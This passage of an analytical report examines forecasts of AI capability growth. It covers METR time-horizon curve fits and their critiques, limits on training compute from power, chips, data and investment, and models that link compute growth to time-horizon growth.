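The contrast between 27 and 340 is weak evidence about which shape is right, because only the single logistic curve was fitted to minimize the error used for scoring. When errors are measured in minutes, the early models have little effect on the total. Missing GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of 100 adds about 11 to the sum of squared errors, while missing GPT-5's by 10% adds nearly 190. METR's fit uses logarithms, which make the squared error on GPT-2 more than 2,000 times as large as the one on GPT-5.

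The bottom row of the table confirms that the fitting method matters. The two-part exponential becomes an ordinary exponential when γ₂ is zero. If it were fitted by the same criterion as METR's curve, it could not fit worse, but its error is more than eight times as large.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that their curves have more parameters than METR's, and that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it. They say their aim is to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. They state the same aim in a later version for the ICML conference, which has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

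### The implied ceiling and the models that passed it

The paper doesn't give the ceiling of the single logistic curve, but two measurements are enough to estimate it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 102 days before the inflection date, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and GPT-5, released 62 days after it, had a horizon of 137 minutes. A logistic curve with that inflection date can pass through both points only if it levels off at about 206 minutes, or roughly 3.5 hours. The published curve typically misses its data by about 5 minutes (the square root of 27), so this estimate could be wrong by 10 or 20 minutes.

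A curve that rises this steeply in 2025 has to be extremely low in earlier years. It puts GPT-4's time horizon at well under a minute, but METR measured about four minutes.

METR had already measured a model above this ceiling when the paper appeared. Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't among the 15, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original task suite. This measurement alone didn't refute the curve, because its confidence interval extended well below the ceiling.

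The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much further above the ceiling. In March 2026 METR estimated its time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, about three and a half times the ceiling. By then METR had switched to its current suite, which it says has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer instead of 14. The switch can't explain much of the gap, since it raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 only from 289 minutes to 320. The lower estimates for Opus 4.6 also exceed the ceiling, at 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks only and 4.8 hours after the largest correction for noisy task lengths that METR couldn't rule out.

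METR's long-run exponential, extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was also far too low, giving a little over 3 hours for February 2026. Ge and colleagues' two-part model stays close to that exponential until about July 2026, so it was far too low as well. The Opus 4.6 result is therefore evidence against both the single logistic curve and METR's long-run exponential, and it fits the faster trend since 2024 much better than either.

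*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the logistic fit first among forecasts in which a trend levels off too soon. Others include United Nations projections in which falling birth rates repeatedly level off, and official forecasts that repeatedly showed the growth of solar power stalling. Alexander chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so the cases can't show how often such predictions fail, but they illustrate that knowing a trend must end is little help in predicting when.

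The result also does not rule out higher ceilings. A curve refitted with a ceiling of 500 hours would be only 2.4% below an exponential at 12 hours.

### Four shapes that fit the same history

Moss's Bayesian reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fits four possible trends in AI ability over time using the same statistical model. Like Nguyen and Fithian's model, this one estimates an ability for each AI system and allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. A linear trend in ability means exponential growth in horizons, and a quadratic trend means superexponential growth. A power law can bend upward or downward, and a saturating curve levels off.

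The four versions make very different forecasts but predict left-out results about equally well. Their total scores differ by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as a tie.

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
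| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Going from one month to 125 years of work takes about 10.6 doublings. The linear trend covers them in 46 months, or 4.4 months per doubling, close to the 4.3 months Moss estimates for current models. The quadratic trend covers them in 25 months, so horizons would have to double every 2.4 months on average in 2028 and 2029, far faster than in any measured period.

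Moss also used a Bayesian analysis to fit a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date. The estimated date barely moved from the prior, which is the probability distribution for what an analyst believes before seeing the data, so METR's results contain almost no information about the date.

The evidence on slowing depends on which family of curves one fits. A power law can allow for slowing, but its estimates here point only to acceleration. A saturating curve fits just as well, so the power-law estimates do not rule out a slowdown.

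METR staff replied that the main analysis left out older models. They expected a linear trend or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the full period since 2019. Moss then added the older data, and the spread of scores narrowed further, to about 3 points. The longer series has a visible kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, which none of the smooth curves fits well. The kink is a reason to be careful with the quadratic trend, because if growth sped up once in 2024 and then stayed at the new rate, a quadratic fitted across the kink would wrongly project further acceleration.

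The replies also disputed Moss's claim that METR overstates 80% horizons by a factor of ten. Moss distinguishes a task of typical difficulty for its length from a task picked at random, which may be hard enough to lower the average success rate. For the newest model in the analysis, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for randomly picked ones.

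METR staff said their method was closer to the random-task definition than Moss had assumed, because it fits one curve to all tasks, however hard each task is for its length. Moss conceded that calling it the typical-task version had been wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's model treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had a human completion time.

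With a linear trend, switching from typical to random tasks delays the forecast date for the one-month 80% horizon from February 2029 to October 2030. Disagreement about the curve's level can therefore affect a forecast date as much as disagreement about its shape. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human times as exact.

### Choosing a shape by its cause

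Moss concludes that "Your priors rule here". A forecaster has to use what is known about the causes of progress to decide which shape of growth to expect.

One possible cause is reliability on individual steps. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With the same even chance, it could complete about 138 steps at 99.5% accuracy and about 277 at 99.75%. Each gain in accuracy is half the size of the one before but still doubles the task length. Ge and colleagues cite this result from Sinha and others. Horizons can thus grow exponentially while accuracy appears to be levelling off.

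This mechanism can produce any of the three growth curves. If the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, growth is exponential. If it can't fall below one in 10,000, horizons level off at about 6,900 steps. If systems learn to notice and repair their mistakes, a wrong step no longer ruins the task, so horizons could grow faster than single-step accuracy suggests. Kwa and colleagues credited past progress mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, but that doesn't show how far either can improve.

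*METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning, which developers have used to train models to reason, takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Spending that starts at 1% of a budget can grow fifty-fold before it reaches half, even if the budget is fixed, but after that it can't grow much faster than the budget. If the recent speed-up came from this one-time shift in spending, the current growth rate is a poor guide to the long run.

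Alexander describes the airspeed record as a sequence of technologies, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, each of which improved until it neared its limit. Ge and colleagues describe base models and reasoning in much the same way, but they disagree with Alexander about what to assume before the next technology has appeared. They assume a plateau unless there is a breakthrough, and leave it to AI experts to judge how likely one is. Alexander thinks anyone who predicts a plateau should explain what will cause it.

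For a trend whose causes nobody understands, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In his version, the chance that a trend *a* years old will continue for at least another *s* years is *a*/(*a* + *s*). He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote in May 2026, and the chance that it would end within two years was 2/9, or 22%. For the faster growth that began in 2024, the chance of ending within two years was 50%.

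## Can compute and investment keep growing at the trend rate?

Growth in compute is one of the best-measured causes of progress in AI, and forecasters can estimate its limits, such as the electricity available for a training run and the money investors will provide. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. To judge whether this can continue, forecasters split the growth into factors and examine each one.

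### How the growth factors multiply

A training run uses a cluster, which is a large group of connected chips:

training compute = cost of the cluster × operations per second per dollar × length of the run × utilization

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. Because the terms multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too.

Epoch AI made a similar split for frontier models since 2018, counting chips instead of dollars. The number of chips grew 1.69x a year, the length of training runs 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. On a log scale, they account for about 41%, 33% and 27% of the growth. Their product is 3.6x, less than the 4.2x that Epoch measured directly, because some models lack data on at least one factor. For models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3x a year.

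| Method | Yearly growth factors | Product | Measured growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | 1.69 (chips) × 1.41 (speed) × 1.53 (length) | 3.6x | 4.2x |
| Price the cluster | 1.9 (cost) × 1.3 (speed per dollar) × 1.53 (length) | 3.8x | 4–5x |
| Price the run | 3.5 (cost) × 1.49 (performance per dollar) | 5.2x | 5x |

The last row has no separate factor for the length of the run. A run that lasts twice as long costs about twice as much, so multiplying cost by length would count length twice. The rows use data from different years, so they are only a rough check on each other.

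Run length is the factor most likely to stop growing. A developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so a very long run risks being out of date before it ends. Epoch AI warns that compute growth could slow after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer. If run length supplies a third of the growth on a log scale, losing it would reduce compute growth from 5x to 2.9x a year, and from 625x to about 73x over four years. To make up the difference, developers would have to increase the number of chips by about 2.6x a year instead of 1.69x.

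Multiplying factors multiplies their errors. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies annual growth of 1.5x in hardware, 2.5x in investment and 3x in algorithmic efficiency to get 11.25x for effective compute, which it rounds down to 10x. If the true factors were all 20% lower or all 20% higher, effective compute would grow 5.8x or 19.4x a year. After five years, the higher rate would yield more than 400 times as much effective compute as the lower one.

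### Epoch AI's case for extrapolating to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that forecasters should assume recent growth will continue unless they find a clear reason for it to stop. It treats compute as the main driver of progress and argues that better algorithms and more data matter largely because they let developers use more compute. The trend in training compute has lasted since 2010, and extending it from 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 fairly well.

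| Quantity | Yearly growth | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest run | 4–5x | About 10^29 FLOP |
| Hardware for the largest cluster | 1.9x | About $200 billion |
| Power for the largest run | 2.1x | About 10 gigawatts (GW) |
| Revenue of leading developers | 2–3x | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to perform 10^29 operations. A summary of Epoch AI's report *What will AI look like in 2030?* gives a more cautious figure of over $100 billion for the cluster.

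In the summary, Epoch considers six arguments for a slowdown and finds none compelling. Making models larger might stop improving them, training data or electricity might run short, or investors might stop paying. Developers might also turn to more efficient algorithms, or use their chips to serve customers instead of training models. Epoch responds that developers can, for example, generate artificial training data and spread a training run over several sites to get enough power. They also have reason to expand training and serve more customers at the same time, since a better model is worth running more often.

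However, rejecting the six arguments one at a time does not establish how likely it is that at least one of them is right. If each of the six risks had an independent 10% chance of breaking the trend, there would be a 47% chance that at least one did. In practice the risks are linked, because investors would be more likely to leave if models stopped improving.

Past technologies also give some reason for caution. Epoch AI compares growth of 4x a year in training compute with the fastest periods of mobile phone adoption (2x a year), solar installation (1.5x) and genome sequencing (3.3x). Those periods lasted between seven and nine years. The compute trend has already lasted longer, which supports extrapolation, but there are few precedents for how such a trend ends.

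### The largest run that power, chips and data allow

A bottleneck analysis estimates how much of each input will be available on a given date and calculates the largest training run that amount could support. The smallest of these training runs is the limit. In 2024, Epoch AI applied this method to training runs in 2030.

| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
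| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million, measured in Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Limited by processing time | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

For power, the analysis starts from about 40 GW of US data center capacity and projects 15% annual growth to about 90 GW in 2030. It subtracts 60 GW for non-AI uses, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest developer might control a third of that and devote 80% of its share, about 8 GW, to one run.

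The AI share is calculated by subtraction, so it is very sensitive to the assumed growth rate. If total capacity grew by 20% a year, it would reach about 119 GW and leave almost 60 GW for AI, twice as much. Growth of 12% would leave only about 20 GW.

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly what growth of 4x a year implies for 2030, would use 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which drew 27 megawatts. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed again, and runs to last three times as long, which spreads the energy use over more time. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

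*AI in 2030* later cited reports that frontier training runs had settled at around two months, slightly shorter than Llama's 72 days. Without the longer runs, the same calculation gives a power requirement of 17 GW. The 8 GW supply would then support a run of only about 10^29 FLOP, which is also what *AI in 2030* projects.

Epoch expected the main constraints on chips to be high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors. A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* names the same two as the bottlenecks in 2025. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. The largest known data center in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. If the largest data center's capacity grew about 2.3x a year from Colossus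 2's level, it would reach 20 million in early 2030. Hyperion would be just below that path.

The data limit follows from the rule that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Efficient training uses roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so the web's estimated 500 trillion tokens of text would be enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters, using about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Twice as much data would allow four times the compute, since the model could double in size too. Epoch's estimate of the limit includes images and video, which raise it, but excludes synthetic data.

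Latency limits the size of a training run, and extra chips can't remove that limit. A run processes its data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time to pass through the model's layers. Larger models have more layers and need more batches. Beyond a certain size, a run could not finish within nine months on current designs.

Taking the constraints together, Epoch concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chips. This shows that the trend is physically possible but leaves open whether anyone will pay for it. The margin for error is also small, because Epoch's low estimate of the power available across several sites would allow a run only a tenth as large.

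At 4x a year, a factor of ten is about 20 months of growth. The delay would keep increasing once power became the limit, because compute could then grow only as fast as power supply and chip efficiency combined. Epoch's central estimates were 1.47x a year for power supply and 1.28x for chip efficiency, or about 1.9x together.

Developers' plans now exceed the central power estimate. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects its data center capacity to grow from 1.9 GW in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW and OpenAI used 80% of it for one run, the run would exceed the projected 8 GW two years early. These plans could be delayed, though a gigawatt-scale data center now takes only about two years to build.

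### Can spending keep pace?

After their first-quarter earnings, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026). Alphabet's new range is $195–205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, 2026).

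Four more years of 77% growth would bring the four companies' spending to

$725 billion × 1.77⁴ ≈ $7.1 trillion in 2030

That is almost a quarter of current US GDP, which is about $30 trillion, and around 7% of current world output. At the same growth rate, their spending would exceed current world output by 2035. The rate is also slightly higher than before. *Data Insights* reported in February 2026 that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, which works out at 60–70% a year.

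But training compute can stay on trend until 2030 without capital spending of $7 trillion. The four companies already plan to spend an average of about $180 billion each in 2026. If one of them built the projected $200 billion cluster over two years, it would spend about $100 billion a year on it, a little over half of that average. Capital budgets also have to cover buildings, computers that serve customers and, at Amazon, warehouses, so less than the full $180 billion is available for such a cluster. Even so, the cluster looks much more affordable than it did in 2025.

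Sustaining the trend beyond 2030 would be harder. If the cost of the largest cluster tripled every year from $200 billion in 2030, it would reach $5.4 trillion in 2033. In a projection of how many large models developers will train, Epoch assumes that investment growth slows to 20% a year after 2030. If chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year and training runs stop getting longer, compute would then grow about 1.8x a year.

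When the slowdown comes depends partly on revenue. *AI in 2030* argues that if developers' revenue keeps growing about 3x a year, it will justify the investment. OpenAI's revenue has grown at roughly that rate. It rose from an annualized $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). By August 2026 it had passed $40 billion, according to The Business Times's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). Revenue doesn't show whether the investment will be profitable, since serving customers also costs money.

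### When the best models used less compute

Developers sometimes choose a smaller training run than they could pay for. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

The article attributes the change to a shift between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large body of text, and in post-training, developers refine it for particular tasks. Most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. In 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training far more productive by teaching models to reason.

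In Epoch's example, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments and data while it was under pressure from competitors. Transformer, an AI news site, adds that companies also had to wait for larger data centers.

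Epoch expected the saving to be temporary, because post-training would soon take up too much of the budget to keep growing so fast. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, a rate that would take it from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute in eight months. Epoch therefore thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, but said that shortages of data or suitable training tasks might prevent this.

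The episode also shows that "frontier" can mean either the largest training runs or the most capable models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of no more than about 1.6x a year, while the trend for the largest runs was 5x a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals. A forecaster who applies the 5x trend to the most capable models is therefore using the wrong series for those years.

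Developers also spend research money outside the final training run. OpenAI's estimated spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5 used a smaller training run. A March 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that final training runs account for a minority of such spending.

Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs may have slowed as well. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth of 5x a year would have produced a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. The list may have been out of date, and a developer could have kept a larger run secret.

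A one-year pause would not by itself prevent training compute from reaching 10^29 FLOP by the start of 2030. Grok 4 was ahead of the path to that figure, so growth of about 4.5x a year from July 2026 would still be enough. *AI in 2030* describes its projection as 1,000 times the compute of current leading models, but 10^29 FLOP is only 200 times Grok 4's compute. Applying the 1,000x to Grok 4 would give a projection five times too high.

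### Models in which investment responds to returns

Economic models are meant to explain the growth in investment that a fitted trend takes as given. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduces a model in which spending on chips and research produces effective compute, which lets AI perform more of the economy's tasks. Output rises as a result, and part of the gain goes back into AI investment.

*GATE* (2025) models investment as the choice of an imaginary planner who maximizes the long-run value of consumption. The planner looks ahead, so investment can rise years before AI earns much money. Adjustment costs make it expensive to add capacity very quickly.

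This approach can project a change in the trend that a straight-line extrapolation would miss, but GATE's estimate of current investment is far too high. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The model's planner invests this much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that did all their work would capture much of that value.

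Potlogea and Ho then allowed for two reasons to invest less. Developers may capture only part of the value of their research, and investors may doubt that AI can automate most work. With both included, investment fell only to about 15% of world output, which is still about 20 times what the four largest American spenders planned for 2026.

Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors may see something the model omits. The second explanation seems more likely when a model's starting value is so far from the measured one. A trend line avoids this problem because it starts at the measured level, but it doesn't explain why growth should continue.

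The model's growth projections depend heavily on how well one task can substitute for another. GATE combines tasks with a formula of this kind:

labor input = (average of [work done on each task]^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A more negative ρ means unautomated tasks hold the economy back more. Suppose AI supplies unlimited work on 30% of tasks and people stay in their old jobs. With GATE's default ρ of −0.65, total labor input can rise to at most 0.7^(1/−0.65) ≈ 1.73 times its old level. With a ρ of −2, the limit is 1.2 times.

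The economist Ben Golub praised the model in a review for Epoch but questioned its use of a fixed ρ, since the way people and AI work together will probably change. He also asked how the results would differ if the model's exponential trends were the early parts of logistic curves. He recommended adding taxes, subsidies and the harms of AI, which could make the planner's choice differ from what companies do or what society should want.

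In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) object that GATE has little basis for its curve relating compute to automation. Before discussing the model in detail, they put the chance of its default projection for 2027, 23% growth in world output, at about one in a thousand. They also doubt that a single number can describe substitution between every pair of tasks, such as trimming a hedge and driving a bus.

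Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, instead criticized GATE's scenarios as too slow. After about three hours with the paper, he concluded that it makes "fatal assumptions" that amount to ignoring superhuman performance. Even the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than his own median forecast.

Epoch itself advises against reading GATE's results as precise predictions. The model is more useful for showing how a change in expected returns might speed up investment or end it early.

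### Counting models above a regulatory threshold

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) still extrapolates, but it combines several series and changes some of them when their combined result looks impossible. The number of models above a threshold matters to regulators because the EU's AI Act, for example, uses a 10^25 FLOP threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks.

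The projection first estimates the compute used in each year's largest training run from investment, hardware performance per dollar and run length. It then estimates the distribution of compute across models from how far other models have historically fallen below the largest, adjusted for the number of models expected near the top. Finally, it projects how many notable models (such as highly cited or state-of-the-art ones) developers will release, draws that many from the distribution and counts those above the threshold.

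| Input or result | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario extends historical trends, including growth of 4.6x a year in training compute. Epoch added up the electricity that all the projected runs would need. The total for 2030 was unreasonably high in both the median and aggressive scenarios, even though each series had looked plausible when extrapolated alone, so Epoch lowered the investment assumed in both scenarios.

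Investment differs by a factor of 33 between the conservative and aggressive scenarios, but the number of models above 10^26 FLOP differs by a factor of less than nine. By 2030, the largest run in the median scenario is far above that threshold, so many ordinary models pass it too. The count then depends more on how many models developers release. It would be more sensitive to investment if the threshold were closer to the largest run.

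The projection also depends on what counts as a model. Epoch counts versions that share an original training run as one model, while a regulator might count each separately. The projection omits models that are never announced or don't qualify as notable. Regulators can rely more on the finding that the number grows quickly even in the conservative scenario, where investment levels off. A fixed threshold meant to cover a handful of leading models would soon cover dozens.

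## How is a projection of compute turned into a projection of capability?

A trend line for capability against time can't show what would happen if compute grew more slowly. Compute grew severalfold a year throughout the period that METR's time-horizon trend covers, so the trend's slope already includes the effect of that growth. Extending the line to 2030 assumes that compute, or a substitute for it, keeps growing as before. A forecaster who expects power or money to run short needs a relationship between capability and compute, which she can use to calculate how capability would grow if compute grew more slowly.

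Compute affects capability in two ways. Developers use it to train larger models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes both effects in a short model.

### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

The first equation makes the time horizon depend on effective compute:

time horizon = F(*A* × *C*)

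Here *C* is training compute, *A* is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms, and F is a function whose shape the model leaves open at first. The second equation, which Whitfill and colleagues take from the economics of innovation, describes how algorithms improve:

yearly change in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*E* is the compute that developers spend on experiments. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. If *A* grows too slowly, this fraction rises and progress speeds up. If *A* grows too fast, the fraction falls. The growth rate therefore settles where the top and bottom grow equally fast:

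growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*

All growth rates here are log growth rates. At the current pace of compute growth, the gap to this steady state halves within months, so the model leaves out the transition.

Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

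Whitfill and colleagues also observe that time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2018 to 2025. This is possible only if γ is also constant, which makes F a power law. Time-horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve time-horizon growth.

The paper estimates γ at about 0.454 and takes λ/β to be about 0.95 from earlier work. Ten times the training compute with unchanged algorithms would multiply the time horizon by 2.8. If all research compute grew 4x a year and algorithms kept pace, horizons would grow 3.4x a year, doubling every 206 days. If compute grew only 2x a year, which is half the growth rate in log terms, the doubling time would be 412 days.

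### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, models of different sizes trained with the same algorithms should fall on a straight line when log time horizon is plotted against log training compute, and the slope should be the same for every set of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

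They fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate intercept for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the intercepts (R² = 0.906).

The points level off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained its small and large models on the same amount of text. The largest models therefore got less out of their compute than they could have. Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have produced the same training result, and R² rose to 0.949.

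The fit holds over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families, and the paper doesn't treat it as decisive. It also tests only the half of the model that covers what larger training runs achieve, because comparing models with the same algorithms can't show whether algorithms would improve more slowly with fewer experiments.

### Seven years of delay

For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues don't need γ, λ or β separately:

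future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

The forecast derives future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press in September 2025, by assuming that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

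Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If growth halves on some date, a milestone that was one year away is delayed by one year, and one that was four years away is delayed by four.

A version of the model in which γ declines as compute grows fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. It also makes the delays longer, so that a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

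The delays are more useful than the dates, because the paper calls its scenario mainly illustrative and later models have beaten its baseline doubling time of seven months. That faster progress is also a problem for the formula, since it suggests that the ratio in the formula has risen. OpenAI's estimated spending on research compute rose 1.8x between 2024 and 2025. If each dollar bought 1.49x as much compute, research compute grew about 2.7x. The paper found that horizons and compute had grown at nearly the same rate, so horizons should also have grown about 2.7x, but METR's fits that start in 2023 or later show growth of 4.6x to 17x a year. The spending figures are rough and cover one company.

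### Research that needs people, or AI, as well as chips

Whitfill and colleagues make experimental compute the only input to algorithmic progress, leaving out both human and AI researchers. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. The paper acknowledges this, and its forecasts apply only while compute remains the main constraint on research.

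An appendix adds human researchers to the model, weighting labor at 0.67 and compute at 0.33 and assuming that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so adding researchers hardly changes the result.

AI researchers could change the projection much more, because their numbers can grow faster than a human workforce. With the appendix's values, if compute growth fell from 4x a year to 2x, the total supply of research labor would have to grow about 6.7x a year, instead of 1.6x, to keep horizons growing at the old rate. This assumes labor can replace experiments fairly easily. If researchers mostly wait for experimental results, no amount of extra labor would be enough.

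Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill, put AI labor back into the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Better AI makes research more productive, which improves algorithms, which makes AI better still. They calculate that this loop would sustain an acceleration on its own if each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9% per point since coding agents launched, so the loop is currently too weak to sustain an acceleration, though they think it is getting stronger.

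A loop below the threshold still speeds up the growth of capability. If compute and staff grow steadily, a loop with a fraction *s* of the required strength eventually multiplies that growth by 1/(1 − *s*). In the model, a 9% return corresponds to a strength of about 0.6 and a multiplier of about 2.5. A 12% return would raise the strength to about 0.8 and the multiplier to about 5.

AI labor doesn't necessarily break the proportionality between compute and capability. If the strength of the AI labor feedback loop stayed constant and all outside inputs grew half as fast, capability would eventually grow half as fast too. But if the loop gets stronger, a ratio estimated from past data will be too low, and a forecast based on it will overstate the effect of a compute slowdown.

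### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

Algorithmic progress might also depend on compute because some improvements work better in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

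The Transformer's efficiency advantage would be 352x if extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 level on a compute trend for notable models in general rather than for the leading ones. A better balance between model size and training data gives a further 3.7x. On a log scale, these two changes make up 88% of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Most of the other improvements they tested gave less than 2x each, at any size.

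The 352x figure comes from a very long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The study also leaves out reasoning models. Still, its results suggest that many projections may be wrong to multiply growth in compute by a separate yearly gain from better algorithms, as if that gain depended only on time. If much of the past gain came from using the Transformer at ever larger scales, a slowdown in compute growth would reduce the algorithmic gain too.

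Whether algorithms appear to improve can depend on the choice of reference model. As compute grows, a recent type of Transformer gains efficiency at about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x.

### Through a capability index

A forecaster can also project a capability index first and then convert it into a time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to about 60% of the models with both kinds of score and checked it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85:

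time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

For GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, it gives about 4 minutes, in line with METR's measurement. For GPT-5, at 2.65, it gives about 3 hours, compared with a measured 2 hours 17 minutes.

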